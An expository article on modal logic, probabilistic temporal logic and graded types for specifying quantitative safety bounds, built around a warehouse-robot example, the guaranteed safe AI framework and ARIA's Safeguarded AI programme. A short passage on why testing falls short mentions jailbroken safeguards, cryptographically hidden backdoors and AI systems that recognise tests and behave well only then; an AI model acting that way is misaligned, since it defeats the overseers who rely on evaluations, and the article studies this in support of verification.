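# Modal and type-theoretic methods for specifying quantitative safety properties of AI systems

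## Background on probability bounds, types and modal operators

A quantitative safety property sets a numerical limit on how often a system may do harm, for instance that a robot crashes on at most one journey in a hundred. Modal and type-theoretic methods express such properties in a formal language, so that a computer can check them against a mathematical description of the system. Modal logic has operators that qualify a statement, such as "necessarily" or "with probability at most 0.01". Type theory assigns labels, called types, to the parts of a program and has rules for deciding whether the labels fit together. Both are older than present-day AI, and the proposal to apply them to it comes largely from an agenda called guaranteed safe AI, which aims for AI systems that carry a checked bound on the probability of harm. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024)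 is the agenda's founding position paper.

### A robot that must not crash

A mobile robot takes 100 steps. At each step, a neural network trained on camera images misses an obstacle with probability 0.001. A backup brake then has to stop the robot, and the brake fails with probability 0.1. If the two failures are independent, the chance of a crash is 0.0001 per step. The requirement is that the probability of any crash in the 100 steps is at most 0.01.

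Multiplying 0.001 by 0.1 in the example is valid only if the brake fails no more often when the camera has just missed something than it does in general. Rain that blurs the lens and wets the floor would break this condition by making both failures more likely. Dalrymple and colleagues apply the same condition to redundant components, such as the different sensors on a self-driving car. If two components each fail at a rate of at most 1/n, they fail together at a rate of at most 1/n², provided that the failures are independent.

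The 0.001 was estimated from test images, and the robot may end up in a warehouse that looks nothing like them. The figure is also assumed to be the same at every step, although a camera that has just missed a glass door will probably miss it again a moment later. Even if all the numbers are correct, getting from one step to 100 steps still requires an argument that a program can check line by line. A robot that could choose its own speed or route would have no single crash probability until someone specified how it chooses.

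### Chains, choices and bounds

The usual mathematical model for such a system is a Markov chain, which consists of a set of states and, for each state, the probabilities of moving to each possible next state. The next state depends only on the present one, not on how the system got there. A simple chain for the robot has two states, "moving" and "crashed". From "moving" it goes to "crashed" with probability 0.0001 and otherwise stays where it is, and it never leaves "crashed". This chain doesn't record whether the robot has just missed something, such as the glass door, so a modeller who worries about repeated misses has to add a state for that.

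A Markov decision process adds choices to a Markov chain. In each state one or more actions are available, and each action has its own probabilities for the next state. Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, explain the idea with a children's board game. The players roll a die and try to pick all the fruit from four trees before a raven reaches the orchard. Four faces each show a kind of fruit, and the player picks a piece of that kind. One face moves the raven. The last face, a basket, lets the player pick any fruit, which is the only real choice in the game. A version with two kinds of fruit, two pieces of each and a raven two steps away has 90 states, and the full game has around 22,500.

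A policy is a rule for making the choices. Fixing a policy turns the decision process into an ordinary Markov chain, which has a single probability of winning. Without a fixed policy, there is a range of probabilities, from the worst policy to the best. A safety requirement on a decision process therefore normally covers every policy. For example, it may require the probability of a crash to be at most 0.01 however the robot chooses its speed.

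Engineers have used such models for safety work for some time. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, cite an early study that compared two airbag designs against the relevant safety standards and identified the causes of the violations. They note that the formulas for safety specifications tend to be fairly simple, but that the analysis can still be computationally demanding when the probabilities are very low or the system has many components.

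An upper bound on a probability is a number that the probability does not exceed. A bound is sound if the true value never exceeds it under the stated assumptions, but a sound bound can still be far from the true value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) gives a worked example whose propositional letters can be read as the parts of a pumping station. The power is off with probability 1/11, each of two pumps is broken with probability 2/11, and the radio is broken with probability 4/11. The station can pump if the power is on and at least one pump works. What is the probability that the station cannot pump?

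Adding up all four numbers gives a bound of 9/11. Leaving out the radio, which has nothing to do with pumping, gives 5/11. A theorem that goes back to the logician Ernest Adams lets us count each pump at half weight, because either one is enough, and this lowers the bound to 3/11. All of these bounds are sound, and none of them assumes independence. The 3/11 bound is exact if the pumps always break together and never while the power is off. If all the failures were independent, the true value would be about 0.12, less than half of 3/11. Researchers in this field repeatedly have to choose between assuming independence and accepting a looser bound.

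### Operators that qualify a statement

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modal Logic* describes a modal as an expression that qualifies the truth of a judgement, with "necessarily" as the standard case. Unlike "not A", "necessarily A" can be true or false when A is true. "Dogs are dogs" and "dogs are pets" are both true, but only the first is necessarily true. Logicians therefore evaluate statements at many possible worlds instead of one. "Necessarily A" holds at a world if A holds at every world that counts as possible from there. If the worlds are moments and only later moments count as possible, the operator means "it will always be the case that A", which is close to a safety requirement.

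To express probabilities, one gives each world a probability distribution over worlds. "With probability at least q, A" then holds at a world if that world's distribution gives the worlds where A is true a total probability of at least q. "At most" can be defined using "at least", since A has probability at most p exactly when "not A" has probability at least 1 − p. Worlds with probabilities between them form a Markov chain. Suppose, as in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on logic and probability, that a machine has two buttons. In its present state, button *a* leaves it where it is with probability 1/2 and button *b* does so with probability 1/4. "With probability at most 0.3, the machine stays put" is then true of *b* and false of *a*.

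These formulas are true or false at a state, so they can be nested. For example, a formula can express that, with probability at most 0.01, the robot reaches a state from which it crashes with probability at least 0.5. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) applies such thresholds to entire paths through a chain, not just the next step.

If A and B are each necessary, then "A and B" is necessary. The operator "with probability at least 0.99" lacks this property, because if A and B each have probability at least 0.99, "A and B" may have a probability of only 0.98. The bound therefore has to change as an argument combines statements, and much of the technical work on quantitative specification consists of tracking it.

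### Types, dependent types and monads

A type is a label for a kind of value. Nat is the type of natural numbers, Bool the type of the two truth values, and Nat → Nat the type of functions from numbers to numbers. In Lean, a programming language that doubles as a tool for writing and checking mathematical proofs, every expression has a type. Typing rules fix which types the larger expressions have, given the types of their parts. The rule for applying a function looks like this:

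```
Γ ⊢ f : A → B      Γ ⊢ a : A
-----------------------------
         Γ ⊢ f a : B
```

The colon means "has type", and Γ lists the variables in scope and their types. If both statements above the line hold, so does the one below. For example, if f is the function that adds one, with type Nat → Nat, and a is 2, then f a has type Nat. If a is instead the truth value "true", the rule does not apply and the type checker rejects the program before it runs.

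A dependent type is a type that depends on a value. The standard example is the type of lists of length n. Orchard, Liepelt and Eades (2019), in *Quantitative Program Reasoning with Graded Modal Types*, write it Vec n t, where t is the type of the elements. The empty list has type Vec 0 t, and adding an element to the front of a list of type Vec n t gives a list of type Vec (n + 1) t. The function that joins two lists has type Vec n t → Vec m t → Vec (n + m) t. Joining a list of 3 elements and a list of 4 must therefore give a list of 7, and the type checker would reject a version that dropped an element.

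A type is a specification, and a program that has the type is guaranteed to meet only that specification. For example, a type may require a function to return a list of the same length as its input. In most languages with such types, a version that loses one element and repeats another still passes, because the length is correct. It fails in Granule, the language that Orchard and colleagues built, because functions there must by default use every input exactly once. A programmer relaxes this rule with a modality on the type. The type t [2] is for a t that the program uses twice, and t [0] is for one that it never uses. Here "usable twice" qualifies a type much as "necessarily" qualifies a statement. The number in the brackets is called a grade.

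Types can express safety properties because a proposition can be treated as the type of its proofs. This principle is fundamental to the system in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuitionistic Type Theory* (2016). For example, "x < y" is a type whose members are the proofs that x is less than y. The entry describes a division program that takes two numbers and a proof that the divisor is greater than zero, and returns the quotient and remainder with proofs that both are correct. "The probability of a crash in 100 steps is at most 0.01" can likewise be a type whose members are its proofs. An algorithm can check whether a given object has a given type, but no algorithm can decide in general whether a type has any members. This makes proof certificates useful, because the search for a proof can use any method, however long, sophisticated or untrustworthy, if a small program checks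 the result.

The last piece is the monad, a way of giving types to programs that do something besides returning a value, such as raising an error, keeping a count or tossing a coin. In *Monads and Effects*, Benton, Hughes and Moggi distinguish the values of a type A from the computations of type A, which have their own type, M A. A monad has two operations. One turns a value into a computation that only returns that value. The other runs a computation, passes its result to a second computation, and runs that.

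*Monads for functional programming* (Wadler, 1995) illustrates monads with a small calculator that only divides. With a monad for errors, (1972 ÷ 2) ÷ 23 gives "return 42", while 1 ÷ 0 gives "raise: divide by zero". The operation that runs one computation after another passes any error along, so the calculator doesn't need a separate check at each stage. With a monad for counting, the same calculator gives 42 and a count of 2 divisions.

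Randomness can be treated in the same way. Let M A be the type of probability distributions over A. One step of the robot's chain takes a state and returns a distribution over next states, so it has type State → M State. Running two steps in sequence means weighting each possible second step by the probability of reaching the state it starts from. A journey is 100 steps run in this way. The type M State does not record how likely a crash is. A graded monad adds this information to the type and combines it when one computation follows another.

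### Probability, degree of truth and confidence

A number between 0 and 1 can mean quite different things in this field, and confusing these meanings leads to errors that no proof checker will detect.

The 0.01 in the robot's requirement is a probability. It concerns an event that either happens or does not, namely a crash by the end of the journey. The probability that two events both occur depends on how the events are related, as well as on their individual probabilities. For example, one toss of a fair coin lands heads with probability 1/2 and tails with probability 1/2, but the probability that it lands both ways is 0. Two fair coins tossed independently also land heads with probability 1/2 each, but the probability that both land heads is 1/4.

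A degree of truth measures how far a statement holds. "The robot keeps a good distance from the wall" might be true to degree 0.8 at forty centimetres and 0.3 at fifteen. Chance need not be involved, since the distance may be known to the millimetre. Logics with degrees of truth usually compute the degree of "A and B" from the degrees of A and B, for example by taking the smaller. Hans Reichenbach and others have nevertheless read probabilities as generalised truth values. Alfred Tarski and Adams objected that the probability of "A and B" is not a function of the two separate probabilities. For safety purposes the objection looks decisive, since taking the smaller value would give a fair coin a probability of 1/2 of landing both heads and tails on one toss.

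A confidence level describes a method of drawing conclusions from data. If a method yields upper bounds at 95 percent confidence, then over many repetitions of the test at least 95 percent of its bounds would be true. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that drives a million miles without a test driver having to intervene, from which they conclude that its failure rate is "probably" below one in a million miles. A car that averages one failure per million miles has about a 37 percent chance of driving a million miles without one. The test therefore supports the bound with only about 63 percent confidence, and reaching 95 percent would take about three million miles without a failure. The inference also assumes that road conditions stay the same, and the paper notes that human drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous cars once they are used to them.

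Confidence levels also arise when a model is too large to solve exactly. Analysts then often use statistical model checking, which Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe as simulating the system many times to get approximate answers with statistical guarantees of their accuracy. An exact calculation might show that a probability is at most 0.01, while simulation might show this only with 99 percent confidence. Neither result accounts for the possibility that the model is wrong. The robot's 0.001 came from a finite set of test images, so it has its own confidence level, which the requirement "the probability of a crash is at most 0.01" cannot express.

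## Why guaranteed safe AI needs a formal specification language

A buyer of a warehouse robot can understand the requirement "at most one crash in a hundred journeys", but a computer can't check it until somebody has written down what counts as a crash, how the robot and the warehouse behave, and what would count as evidence. Dalrymple and colleagues assign these tasks to three components. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its environment. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and the verifier establishes how far the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

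In guaranteed safe AI, the specification should encode society's limits on risk, ideally settled by collective deliberation. The verifier has to give a quantitative guarantee, such as a proof or a bound on a probability. The world model has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, if feasible by including more possible effects than will actually occur.

Without a world model, a specification can only restrict which outputs follow which inputs, as in "brake when the image shows an obstacle." But the actual requirement for a robot concerns collisions, and whether an output leads to a collision depends on the brake, the floor and whoever is standing in the aisle. The AI system can be opaque and trained by any method, as long as the verifier can show that its outputs meet the specification.

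### The definition in symbols

Dalrymple and colleagues restate the definition as four functions in an appendix. A is the set of actions, O is the set of observations, and S is the set of states of the world. Δ(X) is the set of probability distributions over a set X, and P(X) is the set of subsets of X. Π is the set of all policies, and M is the set of all world models.

```
policy          π : (O × A)* × O → Δ(A)
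world model     m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S))
specification   ψ : Π × M → [0,1]
verifier        V : Π × M → P([0,1])
```

A policy maps the history of observations and actions, including the latest observation, to a distribution over next actions. A world model maps a state and an action to a set of distributions over the next state and observation. The set has one member if the modeller is sure of the probabilities. Otherwise it has several, leaving open which is right, and may be a credal set. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend modelling people with sets of distributions, since they doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both accurate and interpretable. A model of a warehouse worker would list the worker's possible actions, and the verifier would have to cover them all.

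For the robot, let ψ(π, m) be the highest probability of a crash within 100 steps that model m allows under policy π. In the two-state chain this is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00995. The verifier returns a set of candidate values, such as the interval from 0 to 0.00996, so it need not find the exact probability. The policy, model, specification and verifier together form a guaranteed safe AI system if the verifier's set lies within a permissible set, here the interval from 0 to 0.01.

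A footnote allows verifiers that never finish but keep improving their estimate, but its condition appears to be reversed. If V(π, m, t) is the verifier's answer at time t, the printed condition is V(π, m, t) ⊆ V(π, m, t′) whenever t ≤ t′. The set can then never shrink, so a verifier that begins with the whole interval from 0 to 1 could never narrow it. An improving estimate needs the opposite condition, V(π, m, t′) ⊆ V(π, m, t), so that each answer lies inside the one before. A user can then stop as soon as the answer fits inside the permissible set, since all later answers will fit too. The printed condition would make sense if V collected the values already ruled out, but the rest of the definition treats V as an estimate of where the true value lies.

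The definition allows ψ to be any function from policies and models to numbers between 0 and 1, whether or not it can be written down. There are far more such functions than finite texts, so most of them cannot be described by any text. But a program can only work on a ψ and an m that somebody has written in a notation with a fixed meaning.

The choice of specification language also limits which requirements can be stated. Dalrymple and colleagues mention PCTL and limits on the probability of reaching certain states. They also want to be able to express counterfactual questions, such as whether the crash would have happened if the robot had stood still, and hyperproperties, which compare several runs of a system, for example to check that its output does not depend on a secret. The reward functions common in machine learning typically cannot express these. Dalrymple and colleagues also rule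 out unbounded scores, because it should be possible to satisfy a specification completely and have nothing left to optimise.

Writing down a specification also lets outsiders dispute it. In other safety-critical industries, developers must state the premises behind their safety claims, and regulators can challenge those premises. Parties that distrust one another can check the same certificate. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with nuclear treaties, several of which were ratified largely because each side could verify what the other was doing.

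### Levels of assurance

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible components by how much safety each would bring if it worked.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Black-box simulator learned from data | Intuitions of human judges | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, tested against human-made ones | Natural language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard set of tests |
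| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written, for limited and tractable properties | Test templates with random contents |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they soundly abstract the laws of physics | Logical formula with neural components for some concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in all possible worlds | AI-written parts, all audited by humans | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
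| 6 | | Hand-written and comprehensive | Sampling that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything humans might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a bound on what remains uncovered after a finite time |
| 9 | | | Sound bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof that humans can read and check |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" says that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8, 9 or 10. Its own definition is more lenient, since it accepts an "asymptotic guarantee", which verifiers at levels 6 and 7 already offer. The difference is large in practice, because sampling that will eventually cover every input doesn't reveal, after a week, how much it has left to cover. A level 8 verifier gives a formula for that amount. Level 9 is enough for formal proofs even if no human can follow them, since the program that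 checks them can be as short as a few hundred lines.

A high level in one column does not make up for a low level in another. For example, a level 9 bound relative to a level 1 world model soundly limits how often the system fails, but only inside a simulator that nobody understands.

The robot's specification is hand-written and narrow, which puts it at level 3. It is easy to write because it concerns the whole system. A collision is simple to define, although nobody has a formal definition of an obstacle in a camera image. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend specifying the whole system when its parts are hard to define. This doesn't solve the problem for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, because whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person and the world, and "harm" has borderline cases. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a causal definition of harm, but only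 as a starting point. A measurable proxy for harm may track it well in normal use but stop doing so once a capable system optimises for the proxy.

### Why testing is not enough

Users got round ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, although OpenAI had evaluated it for several months. Dalrymple and colleagues use this case to argue that tests can find failures but cannot show that none remain. An adversary may be better than the developer's testers at finding dangerous inputs. Someone may have planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off, and cryptography can make such a trigger very hard to detect. A system might also recognise that it is being tested and behave well for that reason. Conditions also change over a long deployment, and powerful AI is itself likely to create situations that nobody has tested.

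Stricter limits require more testing. If the limit were one failure in a billion miles instead of one in a million, the autonomous car would need to drive about three billion miles without a failure, instead of three million, to show that it meets the limit.

Dalrymple and colleagues cite civil engineering as a precedent for doing better. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4 percent per decade. The comparison is a little generous to the agenda, because nobody has an equally dependable theory of how a neural network behaves on new inputs. Dalrymple and colleagues would welcome one, since it might let testers extrapolate from limited trials to a broader range of conditions.

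Their argument shows that conclusions from tests rest on strong assumptions about deployment, but tests remain part of the guarantee. Many of the numbers in any world model of a learned system, like the robot's miss rate, will come from tests. The framework adds a place to write the assumptions down and a way to work out what follows from them. Dalrymple and colleagues implicitly accept that tests are still needed, because they recommend a portfolio in which evaluations that need few resources continue alongside the more ambitious methods.

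### Whether an adequate world model is possible

A sound bound gives no protection if the model behind it is false, and the world may be too complicated or chaotic for an adequate model to exist. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose, for example, that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A policy that provably meets its specification in the model for n steps should then meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.0001 and n = 1,000, this is about 0.905.

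The lower bound (1 − ε)^n on the probability of completing n steps without an error is correct if ε bounds the probability of an error at each step, given that none has happened yet. If ε bounds only the unconditional probability of an error at each step, the guaranteed lower bound is 1 − nε. With ε = 0.0001, the two bounds are nearly equal over 1,000 steps, at about 0.905 and 0.9. Over 10,000 steps, the first is still about 0.37, while the second is zero.

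This error rate is already too high for the robot. Its crash probability within the model is 0.00995. If the model is also wrong with probability 0.0001 at each step, that can add as much as another 0.00995, so the bound for the real warehouse is about 0.02, twice what the requirement allows. The bound stays within 0.01 only if the model is wrong at no more than about one step in two million. In the footnote, ε is given, but estimating it for a warehouse means judging how often something unforeseen will happen, which was the original difficulty.

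Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if AI systems can reliably carry out complicated plans, as the most worrying scenarios assume, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This inference has two weaknesses. First, a planner can choose a plan that avoids whatever it cannot predict and adjust it along the way, but a safety bound has to hold even in situations that nobody chose. Second, the planner's knowledge might sit in network weights that no auditor can read, whereas the framework calls for models that people can inspect.

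Dalrymple and colleagues propose modelling people as sets of possible behaviours, but a set can be too wide or too narrow. If the model lets a worker step in front of the robot at any moment, the highest crash probability it allows may be close to 1, and no verifier can then prove a smaller upper bound. If the model excludes that behaviour, the bound is useful but may be false. Much of the disagreement about the agenda is over whether, for a given task, some set is wide enough to make the bound true and narrow enough to make it useful. Engineers have a good record of finding such sets for aircraft controllers. Elsewhere, even perfect physics would not settle the matter. Dalrymple and colleagues note that whether a molecule is toxic also depends on facts about human cells that physics alone does not supply.

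Proponents of guaranteed safe AI also reply that the objection that a world model may be wrong applies to every approach to safety, since every approach relies on beliefs about the world and a world model only makes them explicit. This is right about guarantees, but it is less convincing as a reason to prefer a world model to testing, because a test drive involves real drivers on real roads that nobody has to describe first. Testing still assumes that tomorrow's roads will resemble today's, which can be a safer or a riskier assumption than the modeller's assumption that the description is right.

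Monitors can handle some of the risk during operation by comparing what happens with what the model allows and handing control to a simpler backup when the two disagree. Limiting the deployment to 100 steps also helps, giving 0.990 instead of 0.905 for ε = 0.0001, but this is a real gain only if someone checks the model again before the next 100.

### What ARIA asked for

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body, has funded an attempt to build such a language through a £59m programme. The programme's first director was David Dalrymple, a lead drafter of the framework paper. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a call for proposals in mathematical theory, appeared in April 2024, a month before that paper. It sought languages in which teams of humans, and later AI systems, could define world models, probabilistic specifications, neural network controllers and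 proof certificates. Each language needs a syntax, meaning operators that build large descriptions from small ones and a format for storing them on a computer. It also needs a formal semantics, which defines the mathematical object each description represents.

The list of things to describe ranged from differential equations and Markov decision processes to large language models treated as probabilistic programs. ARIA cared more about short descriptions than fast computation. It wanted the languages to combine probability with nondeterminism, where several outcomes are possible but have no assigned probabilities, and with partiality, where a process may produce no result. It named a modest class of inequalities between probabilities for specifications and left a richer temporal logic optional.

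World models also had to be composable, even when they were of different kinds. A modeller should be able to join alternative modes, such as a dry floor and a wet one, with rules for moving between them. Models of systems that exist side by side should fit together at their boundaries, so that the robot's model and a forklift's are consistent about what is in the aisle. One model's output should be able to set another's parameters, as when a lighting model determines the camera's miss rate. ARIA also wanted ways to state and prove that one model is a sound simplification of another, or that two models differ by no more than a given amount.

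Version control was the most practical of the requests. If an engineer replaces the robot's brake, it should be possible to update the model of the whole system efficiently and to repair the proof certificate with a correspondingly small change. Otherwise, every modification would require starting verification over. The language also had to represent neural networks of around a hundred million parameters in a form that still allows reasoning about their internal structure.

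ARIA offered up to £3.5m for the first year and expected to make 10 to 16 awards, but its *Safeguarded AI* page eventually listed 22 theory projects. Vineet Rajani and Dominic Orchard at the University of Kent lead one on modal types for the quantitative analysis of probabilistic programs. Orchard co-developed Granule, and Rajani, Barthe and Garg (2024) had already built a type system whose graded modal types represent potentials, cost and probability. Ekaterina Komendantskaya, of Southampton and Heriot-Watt, and Robert Atkey, of Strathclyde, lead a project on quantitative predicate logic as a foundation for verified machine learning. Other teams work on supermartingale certificates, Petri nets, learning theory and several branches of category theory, an abstract mathematics of composition.

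Such a wide spread reflects how little agreement there was on what the language should look like. ARIA thought part of the problem was that mathematical modelling had split into groups unfamiliar with each other's abstractions, and it planned to merge the results into a single dissertation-length definition. By September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* page listed at least seven of the 22 projects as closed. The project on quantitative predicate logic was still active.

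### The change of course

ARIA had also planned to give £18m to a non-profit organisation for machine learning, including AI models that would write world models and search for proofs, but it cancelled this in November 2025. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so many of the abilities he had meant to fund seemed likely to arrive anyway. He also thought it more likely than not that none of the applicants would have won the money.

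Nora Ammann, who had helped to run the programme from the start, succeeded Dalrymple as director, and he became its technical adviser. In May 2026 Ammann published the programme's second thesis in *Safeguarded AI*, which gives two reasons for the new direction. First, AI had advanced faster than expected, so ARIA moved the £18m into tools for modelling and proof. Second, countries had become less likely to agree in time to release powerful AI only through "gatekeepers", which verify its outputs before anyone acts on them, so the programme turned to making society more resilient. ARIA also dropped a planned second round of applications to physical systems and chose cybersecurity as the first field of application.

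The theory projects kept their contracts, funding and objectives. Ammann still wants one common foundation for many modelling languages. It would cover continuous and discrete states, and both uncertainty that probabilities can express (Bayesian) and uncertainty that they cannot (Knightian). Her specifications still include an upper bound on the probability of harm, now measured against what would have happened if the system had done nothing. She also keeps the original comparison with Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model, which led to the database language SQL, but she expects AI agents to be the heaviest users.

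ARIA has since directed its funding for applications to software. By October 2026, its *Safeguarded AI* programme page listed eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims include containing AI agents and protecting code on Android devices. In December, ARIA was inviting further proposals on the programme's funding page, on a rolling basis, for software components with machine-checked proofs of their key security properties. Teams work in eight-week sprints, and a separate red team attacks the results. The programme ends in 2027.

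As a result, most of the applied work has shifted from the original plan of putting bounds on what AI systems do to using AI to prove things about software. These proofs mostly show that a property holds under stated assumptions, without assigning it a probability. The quantitative part of the original plan therefore depends largely on the theory projects.

### The falling cost of proof

In 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues conceded that proving even simple properties of software took a great deal of highly specialised labour. Ammann's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (SoTA Letters) gives the standard example of the seL4 operating-system kernel, whose 9,300 lines took about 27 person-years to verify. AI has changed this quickly. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), its model Claude proved security properties in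 the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. In *AlphaProof Code* (2026), Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues verified key security properties of the code behind the Signal messaging protocol. Their AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of machine-checked proof.

Those proofs rest on about 26,000 lines that no proof checker can verify: the specifications and the description of how the processor executes its instructions. There is roughly one such line for every 250 lines of proof. Metz points out in *Cyber Defence* that somebody has to write the specification before any AI can prove that a program meets it, and designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong once people start using the program. Ammann also warns that getting specifications and assumptions right for a real system "remains genuinely hard". Signal's code at least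 runs on a processor whose instructions people can describe precisely. The robot's warehouse has no such description, and the robot's specification has to include a number.

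## Probabilistic temporal logics

The robot's requirement combines a threshold on a probability with a time limit. Temporal logics express timing with operators such as "next", "until" and "eventually", and probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) adds probabilities to them. *The Satisfiability and Validity Problems for Probabilistic Computational Tree Logic* (Chodil and Kučera, 2025) describes PCTL as the main specification language for systems modelled by Markov chains. Hans Hansson and Bengt Jonsson published it in 1994. They started from computation tree logic (CTL), whose formulas state that something happens on every path through a system or on at least one, and replaced "every" and "at least one" with a comparison between a probability and a threshold.

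### Syntax and meaning of PCTL

Some PCTL formulas are true or false at a state. Others are true or false of a path, which is an infinite sequence of states.

```
state formula   φ ::= a  |  ¬φ  |  φ ∧ φ  |  P⋈r [ψ]
path formula    ψ ::= X φ  |  φ U φ  |  φ U≤k φ
```

Here, a is a label on states, such as "crashed", and ⋈ is a comparison such as ≤ or >. The threshold r is a fraction between 0 and 1, and k is a number of steps. X φ ("next") is true of a path if φ holds at its second state. φ₁ U φ₂ ("until") is true of a path if φ₂ holds at some state on it and φ₁ holds at every state before that. φ₁ U≤k φ₂ also requires φ₂ to hold within k steps. P⋈r [ψ] is true at a state if the total probability p of the paths that start there and satisfy ψ meets the condition p ⋈ r.

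"Eventually φ", written F φ, is short for "true U φ". The robot's requirement is then

```
P≤0.01 [ F≤100 crashed ]
```

"Always φ", written G φ, means that ¬φ never happens, so P≥0.99 [ G≤100 ¬crashed ] is equivalent to P≤0.01 [ F≤100 crashed ]. Software tools use very similar notation. PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, takes a model and a formula such as P<0.1 [ F fail ], and can return the probability or a counterexample as well as a verdict.

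### Working backwards from the end of the journey

A model checker evaluates a formula from the inside out. It labels the states where the smallest subformulas are true, then uses those labels to evaluate the larger ones. Nested probability thresholds therefore cause no special difficulty, because the checker has already labeled the states that satisfy the inner threshold when it evaluates the outer one.

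For a bounded "eventually", let x(k) be the probability that the robot, now moving, crashes within the next k steps. With no steps left it cannot crash. With k + 1 steps left, it either crashes at once or survives and has k steps to go:

```
x(0)   = 0
x(k+1) = 0.0001 · 1 + 0.9999 · x(k)
```

This gives x(1) = 0.0001, x(2) = 0.00019999 and x(100) ≈ 0.00995, so the requirement holds. It would fail at 101, because x(101) ≈ 0.01005.

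A larger chain has one such number for each state, and each update replaces a state's number with the average of its successors' numbers, weighted by the transition probabilities. Suppose the modeller adds a state in which the camera has just missed a glass door and the brake has saved the robot. From this state the camera misses again with probability 0.5, so the robot crashes with probability 0.05, is saved again with probability 0.45 and otherwise returns to normal. Updating both numbers 100 times gives a crash probability of about 0.018 for a journey that starts normally, and the requirement fails. The checker's arithmetic is sound for both chains, so the verdict depends on whether the modeller includes the glass-door state.

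### When the robot has choices

In a Markov decision process the bound must hold for every policy, so the update uses the worst action available in each state. Suppose that the robot can drive slowly, with a crash probability of 0.0001 per step, or fast, with 0.0003:

```
x(k+1) = max( 0.0001 + 0.9999 · x(k),  0.0003 + 0.9997 · x(k) )
```

The maximum probability after 100 steps is about 0.030, which the robot reaches by always driving fast. Even one fast step in an otherwise slow journey raises the probability to 0.01015. The formula is therefore false for the decision process, although it is true for the policy of always driving slowly.

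The computed maximum also covers policies that choose actions at random or use the robot's full history. The worst action depends only on the current state and the number of steps left, so memory cannot increase the maximum. A designer can remove the fast action or check only the policy the robot will follow. Removing the action restricts the robot, but the guarantee then still holds if the network that chooses the speed is retrained.

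### Fixed points and repeated behaviour

For a journey with no time limit, the update becomes the equation x = 0.0001 + 0.9999 · x. Its only solution is 1, so a robot that never parks will crash sooner or later. A value that an update leaves unchanged is a fixed point, and the probabilistic μ-calculus builds its temporal operators out of fixed points. Mio (2013), in *Łukasiewicz μ-calculus*, defines a version whose formulas have a value between 0 and 1 at each state. "Eventually crashed" is

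```
μX. ( crashed ∨ ◯X )
```

where ◯X is the average value of X over the next states, ∨ takes the larger of two values, and μ selects the least fixed point. Taking the larger value would be a mistake for two arbitrary probabilities, but here "crashed" is 0 or 1 at every state. Starting with 0 everywhere and applying the formula repeatedly reproduces x(0), x(1), x(2) and so on. If the robot could park for good, the equation for the parked state would be x = x, which every number solves. The least solution, 0, is the right one.

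These approximations approach the true probability from below, which is dangerous for safety work because stopping early underestimates the risk. A program that stopped once the values changed by less than 0.001 would halt almost immediately and report a crash probability of about 0.0001, when the true value is 1. A sound upper bound needs a different argument, such as a supermartingale certificate.

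The greatest fixed point, written ν, starts from 1 everywhere and describes things that go on forever. Nesting the two gives repeated behaviour, for example that the robot returns to its charger again and again:

```
νX. μY. ( (charger ∧ ◯X) ∨ ◯Y )
```

The inner part, with μ, means that the robot reaches a charger after finitely many steps. The outer part, with ν, means that it does so again and again, forever. Suppose a robot at the charger is back there one step later with probability 0.99 and is otherwise stranded for good. Successive approximations of the value at the charger are 1, 0.99, 0.9801 and so on, converging to 0, so the robot is eventually stranded with probability 1.

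Mio proves that the Łukasiewicz μ-calculus can encode PCTL, including its thresholds. One of the calculus's operations adds two values and caps the sum at 1. Repeatedly adding a value to itself this way gives 1 if the value was positive and 0 otherwise. Applying this to the amount by which a probability exceeds 0.01 therefore tests whether the probability is above 0.01. PCTL can be checked in time polynomial in the size of the formula and the model, whereas *Łukasiewicz μ-calculus* (2015) calls the complexity of its algorithms for the more general calculus "abysmal".

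### The inequalities that ARIA named

In its call for proposals, ARIA said that the specification language "could" support universally quantified disjunctions of conjunctions of linear inequalities relating the probabilities of predicates at different times. This was the smallest class of specifications described in the call.

The phrase is easier to read from the inside. A predicate is a condition on the state, such as "crashed", and Pr[crashed at 100] is its probability at step 100. A linear inequality compares weighted sums of such probabilities. "And" joins the inequalities into conjunctions, "or" joins the conjunctions, and the result has to hold for all values of some variables, such as the policy. The robot's requirement becomes

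```
for every policy:
    Pr[moving at 0] < 1   or   Pr[crashed at 100] ≤ 0.01
```

The "or" appears because "if A then B" means "not A, or B". ARIA's first programme thesis treats this if-then form as the typical pattern: if one condition holds at some time, the probability that another holds at a later time lies within a given range.

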